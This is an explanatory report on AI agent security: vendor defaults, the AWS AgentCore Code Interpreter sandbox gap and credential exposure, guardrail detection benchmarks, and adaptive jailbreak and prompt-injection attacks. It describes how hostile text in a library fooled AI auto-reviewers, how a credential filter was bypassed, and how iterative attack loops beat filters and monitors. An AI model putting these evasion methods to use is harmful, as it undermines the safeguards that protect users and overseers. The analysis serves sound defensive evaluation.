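The official definition of "secure by default" rules out both extra charges and extra work for the user. Some protections for agents are free but off by default, so users have to turn them on. Workspace Trust in Cursor is one example. Sophos notes that the same is true of a sandbox that users turn on with the command /sandbox, and of the containers in OpenClaw, an agent that customers run themselves. Adversa AI found more generally that customers have to assemble safe configurations themselves.

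Other protections depend on the customer's plan. Any Codex user can export activity records if they run a system to receive them, but OpenAI offers the ready-made logs in its Compliance Platform only to Enterprise and Edu customers. CISA and its partners ask for security logs at no added cost, so OpenAI meets the request only for customers who can build their own collection system. OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode separately from the ordinary settings, and buyers should ask which plans include it and who has to turn it on.

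Cursor ties more of its protection to price. Most of the controls that let an administrator enforce a policy across a company are Enterprise features. For Grok Bot, an agent that works on a hosted computer, Cursor's guide recommends restricting network access and recording the agent's actions. By default, a team's bots can reach any site and recording is off, and only Enterprise customers get the controls to change either setting. Cursor also turned on Remote Control, which connects a user's computers to Cursor's phone app, by default for everyone except Enterprise organizations, so the looser setting applies to small teams, which are the least likely to have a security specialist.

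Microsoft's October 2026 announcement is harder to judge by this rule. The company's new Guardian Agents watch other agents, investigate when the risk changes, and recommend or apply limits on what an agent can reach. Guardian Agents are part of Project Perception, a security system that shares its register of agents with Agent 365. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also increasing the number of local agent types it can discover from 25 to 60, including Claude Code and Codex.

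Charging for a service that oversees other companies' products would not in itself conflict with the definition of "secure by default", because such a service is closer to a management tool than a built-in safety feature. There would be a conflict if one of Microsoft's own agents resisted common attacks only when the customer had also licensed these tools. A buyer can check by asking Microsoft which licence each control requires and then testing the agent without those licences.

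### The dispute over approval fatigue

Vendors have a serious argument against strict defaults. People who face too many approval requests stop reading them or turn the protection off, which is known as approval fatigue. OpenAI says it added Codex's automatic reviewer to reduce the number of interruptions. In its hardening guide, Cursor advises companies to exempt its traffic from a type of network inspection so that users don't "disable security" to get the product working.

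Some critics of loose defaults also object to constant approval prompts. *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a complaint on Cursor's user forum, rejects asking people to approve every command because "that's not agentic at all".

The argument against optional protections is that they do little for most customers, who never change a default. Cursor has tended to respond to security reports by adding optional settings. In May 2025, Nvidia's researchers told the company that its auto-run mode let agents run commands without explicit permission. Cursor then offered users a way to disable the mode (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This option helps users who hear about the risk and find the setting.

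Neither side offers much data on how many users change their settings. The closest evidence is a study by the security company Apiiro of the "Don't Ask Again" option in Claude Code. The option saves the user's approvals in a file on their computer, and a saved approval can include a password or key. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. Apiiro also found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings files and saved agent conversations.

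These are counts of secrets, not users, so they can't show what share of users choose permanent approval. They do show that some developers use the option and then publish the file without noticing what it contains. Vendors can cite the use of permanent approval as a sign that people want fewer prompts, while critics can cite the published secrets, because these developers were relying on the product to store their approvals safely.

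Automatic review is the vendors' main compromise. Codex's reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. It denies those it rates as critical risks, and if the review fails or times out, the action does not run. But the reviewer is itself an AI agent, and the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that worked against both this mode and Claude Code's auto mode. The attack used hostile text spread through a software library's source code and required no unusual configuration. In Codex, at least, the user has to choose automatic review.

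A sandbox is a better way to reduce approval prompts, because an agent does not need permission for actions that the sandbox already keeps within safe limits. With Codex's defaults, a developer can run tests a hundred times without seeing a prompt, but sees one when a command tries to reach the internet. Fewer prompts should make each one easier to take seriously, although a tired user can still approve a harmful action. A sandbox may also block useful actions, such as inspecting a browser tab, according to Software Mansion, a software company. The company also warns that network limits work only together with a sandbox, since the model could otherwise reach the internet through an unrestricted command.

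## Sandbox isolation: what is promised and what testers found

A sandbox can replace many approval prompts, but only if it confines the code running inside it. Vendors often call such code "isolated" without saying from what. For example, AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* states that execution "remains isolated and secure". "Isolated" can refer to at least four kinds of separation, and a product can provide one without the others.

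| Isolated from | What this prevents | How a vendor can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | One customer's code reads another customer's data | A separate virtual machine for each session |
| The host | Code takes over the computer it runs on | A virtual machine with its own operating system |
| The network | Code sends data out or receives an attacker's commands | Network rules that the code cannot change |
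| The customer's own credentials | Code uses the customer's access to other services | No credentials in the sandbox, or ones with very few permissions |

On a laptop, Codex's sandbox mainly controls access to files and the network, because no other customers share the machine. A cloud service also has to keep its customers apart. AWS's Nitro Sandboxes, launched in November 2026, do this by giving each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), the feature costs nothing extra, but customers have to turn it on, and they get half the computing power on some types of machine. A separate kernel does not by itself stop code from contacting an outside server or using a password that the customer has left where the code can reach it.

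### What AWS promised for Code Interpreter

AgentCore Code Interpreter is an AWS service that runs code for AI agents in a sandbox. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks about sales trends, the model writes a short program and Code Interpreter runs it, which is more reliable than having the model do the arithmetic itself. But hidden instructions in the spreadsheet could lead the model to write a program that serves an attacker, and the sandbox then has to limit the damage.

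AWS used the phrase "complete isolation" for two promises. In its launch post, *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* (2025), AWS promised isolation "from other workloads and the broader AWS infrastructure", which covers other customers and the host. In the documentation for Sandbox mode, one of the service's network settings, AWS promised "complete isolation with no external access". Testers disproved only the promise of no external access.

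### The gap in Sandbox mode

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that Sandbox mode still allowed one kind of outbound network traffic, which could let an attacker control the code from outside and extract data. The attacker would first need to get code into the interpreter, for example through a prompt injection. The data they could then steal depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. In its own test account, BeyondTrust extracted mock customer records, passwords and financial data.

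BeyondTrust's timeline shows that AWS changed course more than once.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap to AWS |
| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduces it |
| 22 October 2025 | AWS acknowledges the impact after BeyondTrust submits a full demonstration |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a more robust one |
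| 23 December 2025 | AWS says it will change the documentation instead |
| 30 December 2025 | AWS gives the gap a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and sends the researcher a $100 gift card |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the gap |

Press reports from March 2026 predate the remedy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* correctly reported at the time that AWS had updated its documentation instead of issuing a patch. BeyondTrust has since described the remedy at the top of its post, but later passages still say that AWS decided not to fix the problem.

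Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found the gap and reported it to AWS on 17 November 2025, the same day AWS told BeyondTrust about the withdrawn fix. Because two teams reported the gap separately and AWS reproduced the first team's finding, a testing error is very unlikely.

The old set-up instructions described Sandbox mode as an "isolated environment with no external access". AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* now describes it as "Environment with limited external network access".

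AWS said its services were "operating as expected" and that it had left the other traffic open so that sandbox mode could reach S3, AWS's storage service. BeyondTrust agrees that S3 access was a key customer requirement. For customers who needed complete network isolation, AWS recommended VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a customer-controlled private network. AWS said this mode also gave customers complete control over the other traffic.

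This explains why the gap existed, but it doesn't justify the original wording, because a service can work as its engineers intended and still contradict its description. AWS's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its decision to deploy a fix in November. And the April remedy showed that S3 access didn't depend on the gap. When cloud specialist Gebala tested the service on 26 April (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026), Sandbox mode could still connect to S3, but the route that BeyondTrust had used was closed. Still, the withdrawal of the first fix suggests that the gap was difficult to close without breaking something else.

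Gebala suggests that Unit 42 may have described Public mode, which allows full internet access, under an older label. This is unlikely because AWS's *Resource and session management* already listed Sandbox and Public as separate settings in September 2025, and Unit 42 found that direct connections to outside servers were blocked, which would not happen in Public mode.

### The virtual machines held, but credentials were within reach

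BeyondTrust praised AWS for the strong isolation its virtual machines provide and said other vendors of agent services offer nothing as solid. Neither BeyondTrust nor Unit 42 reported reaching another customer's data or taking over the host. Unit 42 did find that code in the sandbox could see identifiers from an internal AWS account and write to one location in AWS's log storage. AWS replied that this was expected and that the access was narrowly restricted.

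Isolation from the customer's own credentials was much weaker. A customer can attach a role, a set of permissions for using other AWS services, to the interpreter. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that, even in Sandbox mode, someone allowed to run code in the interpreter could obtain the role's temporary credentials and use them elsewhere. For example, an analyst who has access to the interpreter but not to the payroll database could use the role's credentials to read that database if the role has access to it. AWS had a text filter meant to block requests for the credentials, but Sonrai Security got around it easily.

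AWS told Sonrai Security that this was expected behavior and that customers are responsible for limiting the role's permissions. It then published a new page, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", whatever the network mode. This warning had been missing, but AWS had never specifically promised to keep the role's credentials from the code, although a customer could easily have read "complete isolation" that way.

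The warning matters because some customers start with a very powerful role. AWS's starter toolkit sets up an agent and creates a role for it. BeyondTrust found that this default role could read every S3 storage area in the customer's account, use all of the account's DynamoDB databases and retrieve every password or key in Secrets Manager. A customer can also easily attach the role to an interpreter, because several AgentCore services accept the same roles. Fisher (2026) objects in *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* that AWS itself published these permissions as the starting point, so they were not a developer's mistake.

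In the second part of its research, Unit 42 found that the default role also let one agent read or alter the memories of every other agent in the account, and run code in any of the account's interpreters. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the toolkit's roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". By AWS's account, customers have to replace the default role before an agent deployed with the toolkit is safe to use, so the toolkit is not secure by default.

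In September 2026, BeyondTrust described two vulnerabilities in the software library that developers use to connect their agents to Code Interpreter. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), if the customer had attached a role and passed untrusted input to one particular function, an attacker could use the flaws to run commands in the sandbox and obtain the role's credentials. These tests did not break the virtual machine's isolation either. AWS had to issue a second fix because the first could be bypassed.

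AWS gave both library flaws CVE numbers, the public identifiers that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Its bulletin on the second flaw is *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). According to Gebala, the gap in Sandbox mode received no CVE number because AWS classed it as documented behavior. Yet AWS had scored that gap at 7.5, slightly above the 7.3 it gave each library flaw. One practical reason for the difference in treatment is that customers had to update the library themselves, whereas only AWS could repair the sandbox. But a public notice about the sandbox would also have been useful, because customers could have reduced the role's permissions while they waited for the repair.

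### How a gap between claim and product can close

When its product fell short of its description, AWS changed the product, changed the description and moved customers to another mode. These three responses had very different effects on customers who had relied on the original wording.

The April 2026 product change helped the most people. Code Interpreter runs on AWS's own systems, so the change protected customers without their having to install anything or even know about the problem. It brought Sandbox mode close to the original promise, but code can still reach S3. Gebala notes that an attacker could in theory use S3 to extract data if the role's permissions allowed it, but he did not test this.

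The remedy also came 226 days after BeyondTrust's report, and it could not recover any data already stolen. BeyondTrust does not report any real attacks. Customers may find it hard to check whether they were attacked, because Sonrai Security found that AWS does not log individual uses of the interpreter by default. The logs do record activity with stolen credentials, but under the interpreter's name, so it can look legitimate.

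Changing the documentation made the claim accurate, which helps anyone who reads it before choosing a mode. It was also the only change AWS planned to make to Sandbox mode between 23 December and the publication of the findings. It did very little for customers who had already chosen a mode. They would have had to reread a page they had no reason to revisit, notice that "no" external access had become "limited", and work out that data could therefore leak. Unit 42 quotes a more specific sentence from the revised guide, which named the kind of traffic that was still allowed. By May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* mentioned only access to S3, which fits the April remedy.

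The original wording may also have affected which permissions customers granted. Unit 42 argues that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter permissions they would never give one with internet access. It offers no figures, but the reasoning is plausible because powerful credentials seem less dangerous in a place that nothing can leave. Customers who reasoned this way would need to review the role's permissions, but they would not learn that from the new wording on the set-up page.

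VPC mode can provide the isolation that AWS first promised, but customers have to configure it themselves. AWS's requirements include security groups (rules about which systems may connect), permissions and private connections to the AWS services that the agent needs. Gebala's first attempts to run code in this mode timed out because a security group rule was missing. VPC mode also seems to have arrived late. When BeyondTrust reported the gap in September 2025, AWS's documentation listed only Sandbox and Public, so customers who picked Sandbox had chosen the strictest setting available. In July 2026, the console instructions on the set-up page still listed only those two, and the sample code selected Public.

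VPC mode had the same gap until the customer added another product. Gebala ran the same test in all three modes and found the route open in VPC mode, even though the private network had no connection to the internet. He did not set up an attacker's server to prove that data could get out. The route closed when he added AWS's DNS Firewall, which filters requests to look up internet addresses and costs extra. AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could use this firewall, and its promise of complete "control" over the traffic is compatible with Gebala's result. But a customer who read only that VPC mode "provides complete network isolation" could easily have missed the need for the firewall. By late April 2026, customers who had moved to VPC mode without adding it were more exposed to this kind of leak than those who had stayed in Sandbox mode.

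## Detection rates of guardrail products

A guardrail tries to block a hostile instruction before the model follows it, while a sandbox limits the damage afterward. A guardrail's detection rate depends heavily on which texts the tester chose.

### How a guardrail classifies text

Many guardrails are small language models trained for one task. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *PIGuard*, a free detector, reads a single prompt and classifies it as "injection" or not. Such classifiers typically give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

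In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report results for their company's detector at two thresholds. At the looser threshold, it caught 98.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. At the stricter one, it caught 95.4% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.9% detection and 1.0% false alarms for this product, although no single setting gives both.

Other guardrails are larger models that write out a verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can answer "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial", and the customer has to decide how to treat "Controversial". *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests if "Controversial" counted as harmful and 82.3% if it didn't.

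Every test of a guardrail produces four counts. The counts below follow from the rates that *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) reports for one run of Lakera Guard, a commercial filter.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 190 | 189 | 379 |
| Harmless prompts | 7 | 114 | 121 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

- Recall = flagged attacks / all attacks = 190 / 379 = 0.501
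- Precision = flagged attacks / everything flagged = 190 / 197 = 0.964
- Accuracy = correct decisions / all prompts = (190 + 114) / 500 = 60.8%
- False-positive rate = flagged harmless prompts / all harmless prompts = 7 / 121, or about 0.058, which the study gives as 0.057

Many leaderboards rank products by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This filter's F1 score is 0.66. It missed half the attacks, but a buyer who saw only its precision would think it was excellent.

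### The Edinburgh study

Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, searched for guardrail products in the summer of 2024 and found 13, of which nine were proprietary. They tested only seven, because most of the proprietary vendors did not take part. The seven were four open-source tools and three proprietary products: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. Palit and Woods write that they tested four closed products, but their tables list only these three. Lakera gave them free access.

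Their test set had 500 prompts, 75.8% of them malicious. They designed many of the attacks for four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. They wrote some attacks by hand and generated the rest with three automated tools. Each product judged the prompts twice, once alone and once with the application's own instructions in front. These are the results with the instructions included:

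| Product | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 0.709 | 0.140 | 74.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.562 | 0.363 | 58.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.480 | 0.074 | 58.8% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 0.453 | 0.148 | 55.0% |
| Vigil | 0.416 | 0.041 | 54.8% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 0.319 | 0.099 | 46.0% |
| LangKit, canary scanner | 0.139 | 0.000 | 34.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, asked to judge each prompt | 0.989 | 0.859 | 78.4% |

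The seventh product, Rebuff, needed several minutes per prompt and timed out. Lakera Guard did best of the products, but it missed about 110 of the 379 attacks and flagged one in seven harmless prompts. Azure Prompt Shield raised half as many false alarms but missed more than half the attacks.

The study's breakdown of results by attack source is less reliable. It shows ChatGPT-3.5 missing every handwritten attack when the instructions were included, which is inconsistent with a recall of 0.989.

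### Newer tests of the same products

The Edinburgh scores are out of date, because vendors have had two years to change their products. More recently, Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Both teams used the public Deepset dataset of 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts, so their results are directly comparable.

| Product | Recall, Palit and Woods | False positives | Recall, Waibl and colleagues | False positives |
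|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 70.7% | 0.7% | 91.6% | 16.0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 1.0% | 40.3% | 0.8% |

Lakera Guard now catches many more of these attacks but raises far more false alarms. LLM Guard's results have hardly changed. Waibl and colleagues used Lakera's default policy, so the results for Lakera Guard describe the product as shipped. According to API Evangelist, enterprise customers can adjust the sensitivity of Lakera's detectors. Lowering it may reduce both false alarms and recall.

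A guardrail can catch most attacks while raising few false alarms. Across two prompt injection datasets, PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. Both datasets are public, so either product's developers may have trained on them.

The results were much worse for jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them, but it also flagged an average of 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, across the three test sets that Waibl and colleagues used to measure false alarms. PIGuard flagged 58.5% of these requests. A vendor could fairly object to labeling them harmless, since a user who wraps an innocent question in a jailbreak may well be probing the system. But Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of 300 plainly worded, clearly harmless requests, which this objection doesn't explain.

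General-purpose models did better on this task. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks and flagged 12.5% of the harmless imitations, but it took about a second per prompt, compared with a fifth of a second for Lakera Guard.

Waibl and colleagues did not test Azure Prompt Shield. More recent figures for it come from its competitors.

### How a headline figure can mislead

A filter that flags every prompt would be useless, because it would stop all legitimate work. On the Edinburgh test set, it would have an accuracy of 75.8%, the share of prompts that were malicious, and an F1 score of 0.86. Both figures are higher than any of the products scored with the application's instructions included.

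Accuracy figures mean little unless the vendor also states the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test. Attacks are far rarer in real use than in most tests. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, used a roughly even split in its comparison of guardrails. An even split is a sensible way to measure recall and false positives with few samples, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a customer will see.

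Suppose a company's assistant receives 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are attacks. With the recall of 0.501 and false-positive rate of 0.057 from the Edinburgh run without instructions, Lakera Guard would catch about 5 attacks and raise about 569 false alarms:

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.501 ≈ 5
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.057 ≈ 569

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, although the precision in the test was 0.964. The drop is due entirely to the smaller share of attacks. The table applies other published rates to the same 10,000 prompts.

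| Rates used | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, Palit and Woods, without instructions | 5 | 569 |
| Lakera Guard, Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 9 or 10 | 1,439 |
| PIGuard, Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 9 | 30 |

A company could review 30 alarms by hand, but with 1,439 it would probably turn the filter off or stop reading the alarms, much as users stop reading approval requests. There may be fewer false alarms in actual use, because test sets often include harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Palit and Woods wrote 30 of their harmless prompts that way.

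Small tests can't establish whether a product's false-positive rate is low enough. Waibl and colleagues point out that a product with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless prompts would trigger about 130 false alarms.

### Why results vary between tests

Palit and Woods report that all the tools did better on the Deepset prompts than on their own Edinburgh set. They suggest that the Deepset attacks are simpler and that vendors may have trained on them. But much of the improvement comes from the mix of prompts. About 60% of the Deepset prompts are harmless, compared with 24% of the Edinburgh prompts, which raises the accuracy of a filter that flags very little. Azure Prompt Shield's accuracy rose from 58.8% on the Edinburgh prompts with the application's instructions to 77.3% on Deepset, even though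 its recall fell from 0.48 to 0.389. If its recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same, its accuracy would still have risen to about 75%.

Lakera Guard's recall was almost the same on Deepset (0.707) as on the Edinburgh set with instructions (0.709), but it was only 0.501 on the Edinburgh set without instructions. The explanation that Deepset is easier or more familiar therefore fits the comparison without instructions better. It doesn't fit LLM Guard, whose recall was lower on Deepset (0.414) than on the Edinburgh set without instructions (0.604).

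*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides stronger evidence that familiar prompts inflate scores. Young tested ten freely available guardrail models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points. Training on public prompt sets is a likely cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder, because many of them disguised a harmful request as business or research.

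Similarly, Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* says that developers have fitted their products to the public test sets so closely that the scores have become uninformative, and that 99% accuracy on one of them does not mean a product is effective in practice. Goehausen and Sousa think these sets are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a large model, including their own.

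Results also depend on several features of the text itself:

- **Language.** *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) used the same 4,417 attacks in English and Russian. The recall of Meta's Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.66 in English to 0.529 in Russian. An Nvidia model did slightly better in Russian, so the loss is not inevitable.
- **Format.** *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai post, compared detectors on attacks hidden in emails and in tables. Sentinel's recall was 0.82 on the emails and 0.02 on the tables. PIGuard's was 0.96 and 0.94.
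- **Missing context.** A request to summarise a novel is normal for a general chatbot but suspicious inside a document that an assistant is translating. Adding the application's instructions in the Edinburgh study raised Lakera Guard's recall from 0.501 to 0.709, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 0.057 to 0.14. LLM Guard got worse on both measures.
- **Trigger words.** Filters can mistake harmless text for an attack because it contains words that attackers often use. WashU Engineering's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* describes NotInject, a set of 339 harmless examples built to measure this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the false-positive rate of IBM's Granite model on this set rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three.

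False alarms may be especially common for software teams. Unit 42 compared the guardrails of several AI platforms and found that they often mistook harmless code review requests for attacks. Some attacks that used role-play or indirect requests got through. Buyers should therefore test a filter on their own documents and prompts, in the languages their staff use.

### Who runs the comparisons

Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) notes that some vendors report detection accuracy of 95 to 98% or higher. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits when buyers doubt such figures, but vendors do publish them. SafePrompt advertises "above 95% accuracy", and NeuralTrust reports 99.8% detection for one of its models. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* advertises a "PINT Score" of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.16%.

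| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| SafePrompt: "above 95% accuracy" | The vendor's own "honest comparison" of seven tools, which names SafePrompt the best for most developers |
| Lakera: 97.7% PINT score | Lakera's own test of 3,007 English inputs, which it keeps private |
| NeuralTrust: 99.8% detection of indirect prompt injection, with 0.6% false positives | The vendor's own benchmark |

Lakera keeps the PINT inputs private for a good reason: competitors could otherwise train on them. It says it never trains Lakera Guard directly on the inputs, and it invites other vendors to have their products scored. But some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database and from Gandalf, its online game in which players try to trick a model. Lakera also uses Gandalf and its databases to develop Lakera Guard. The product therefore has an advantage on attacks of the same kind, even if it was never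 trained on the exact inputs.

The false-positive rate of 0.16% is even harder to compare with outside results. Goehausen and Sousa report that Lakera advertises rates as low as 0.1 to 0.2% in its product literature, and that these come from an internal benchmark with the product tuned for each customer. If so, they describe the product after the vendor has helped configure it, whereas Waibl and colleagues measured 16.0% on Deepset with the product as shipped. Both figures can be accurate, but a customer who keeps the default settings should expect something closer to the outside result.

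Splunk at least names the single public dataset it used to score its prompt injection detector, so outsiders can repeat the test. But Goehausen and Sousa expect that dataset, among others, to be in the training data of most modern detectors.

Some vendors go further and rank their competitors. GuardionAI's *Agent Security Benchmark* promises "Independent benchmarks", but GuardionAI's own product, ModernGuard, is in first place.

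| Rank | Product | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GuardionAI ModernGuard | 86.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| 2 | Azure Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| 3 | Google Cloud Model Armor | 18.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

Four more products, including Lakera Guard and LLM Guard, are listed in fifth to eighth place without results. GuardionAI ranks products by F1. ModernGuard's high recall raises its F1 score, and its false-positive rate, the highest in the table, hardly lowers it. The published figures imply that nearly 60% of the test prompts were attacks. A filter that flagged every prompt would therefore have an F1 of about 74% and rank second.

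The low recall of the other three may still be real. If so, Model Armor misses about nine attacks in ten, and Google's statement that it "protects against" prompt injection would be a poor description. But GuardionAI chose the sensitivity settings and the attacks, some of which adapt to the system's responses. The 10.7% recall gives buyers a reason to test Model Armor but does not establish its detection rate.

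It is fairer to compare products at the same false-positive rate, as NeuralTrust says it did. It claims to detect 59 percentage points more jailbreaks than Azure and 18 more than AWS. Goehausen and Sousa also match the rates where they can, and they report that vendors and researchers publish the false-positive rate less often than any other measure. Their own detector comes first on 8 of the 15 sets on which they rank detectors.

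Goehausen and Sousa are unusually open about the limits of this result, but their method still favours their product. They trained the detector on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every prompt. The detector had therefore always seen other examples from the same collections, while the competitors' scores came from earlier publications. When they held back whole collections instead, the detector scored much lower on one built around role-play than it did on average.

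Guardrails AI's *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* promotes another comparison by a vendor. Waibl and colleagues observe that Guardrails AI's own products rank first in most of its categories. The company has published the data and code, so competitors can check the ranking.

A vendor's product can also do well in a test that someone else designed. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took top places in GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built from 40 datasets. The best models scored 85 to 86%, including on languages that IBM had not trained them on. This is better evidence than a vendor's own leaderboard, but the score covers harmful content in general and is weak evidence of how well the models detect prompt injection.

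### The reply that a filter is one layer

Vendors and many of their critics agree that a filter does not have to catch everything. Mindgard calls guardrails a layer of defence rather than a guarantee, and the Mozilla.ai post describes them as one part of a larger system. Unit 42 points to the model's own safety training as another layer, because the model can refuse a harmful request that the filter missed.

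There is a good case for using a filter, but how much protection it adds depends on which attacks it misses. Suppose a model follows 10 out of 100 hostile instructions, and a filter with 70% recall is placed in front of it. If the two fail independently, about 3 attacks succeed. If the 30 attacks the filter misses include all 10 that the model follows, all 10 still succeed. Both process the same text, so an instruction that gets past one may well get past the other. Permission rules and sandboxes avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the text is worded.

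The argument also doesn't account for false alarms. If a company adds a second filter and blocks whatever either one flags, it will catch more attacks but also block more harmless work. Splunk warns customers that overly aggressive filtering may interfere with legitimate use.

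## Attack success when the attacker can adapt and retry

Nearly all the guardrail results above come from fixed test sets, lists of attacks that testers write in advance and do not change in response to the defence. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again. Tests that allow such adaptive attacks usually find much higher success rates.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on three recent Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model, according to AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute. A vendor that had tested only these disguises could truthfully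 have reported near-perfect resistance. But almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and most took only one or two revisions.

An adaptive test repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker, who may be a person or a program, writes one or more attacks.
2. **Try.** The attacker runs them against the defended system.
3. **Score.** The attacker checks how close each one came to the goal, for instance whether a filter flagged it and what the agent did next.
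4. **Revise.** The attacker keeps the most promising attempts and changes them in light of the scores.

The attacker adapts and retries until an attack works or the tries run out. The test result therefore depends on how many tries the tester allows, what the attacker can observe and what counts as success.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used this loop against 12 defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

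They used four methods, choosing for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help. This requires access to the model's internals, and the team considers it unreliable. They used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model gets five tries per session, sees how the target responds, and is trained to repeat whatever scored well.
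- **Search.** A language model writes variations on the best earlier attempts, much as a breeder selects animals, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers keep the model on the user's task or tell it to refuse harmful requests | 95% or more for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
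| Training | Developers train the model on known attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
| Filtering | A separate model screens the text | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check looks for signs that the text has changed the model's behavior | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

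Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures. They tested each defence largely as its developers had, so the tasks, models and definitions of success vary. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a chosen phrase, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent carry out a harmful action.

Seven of the defences can be compared a little more closely, because the team ran them with the same models on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks. The results depended on the model as much as on the defence. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a vendor could have reported 0% with any filter in front of this model. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Some defences therefore helped, but the fixed test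 could not have shown which ones.

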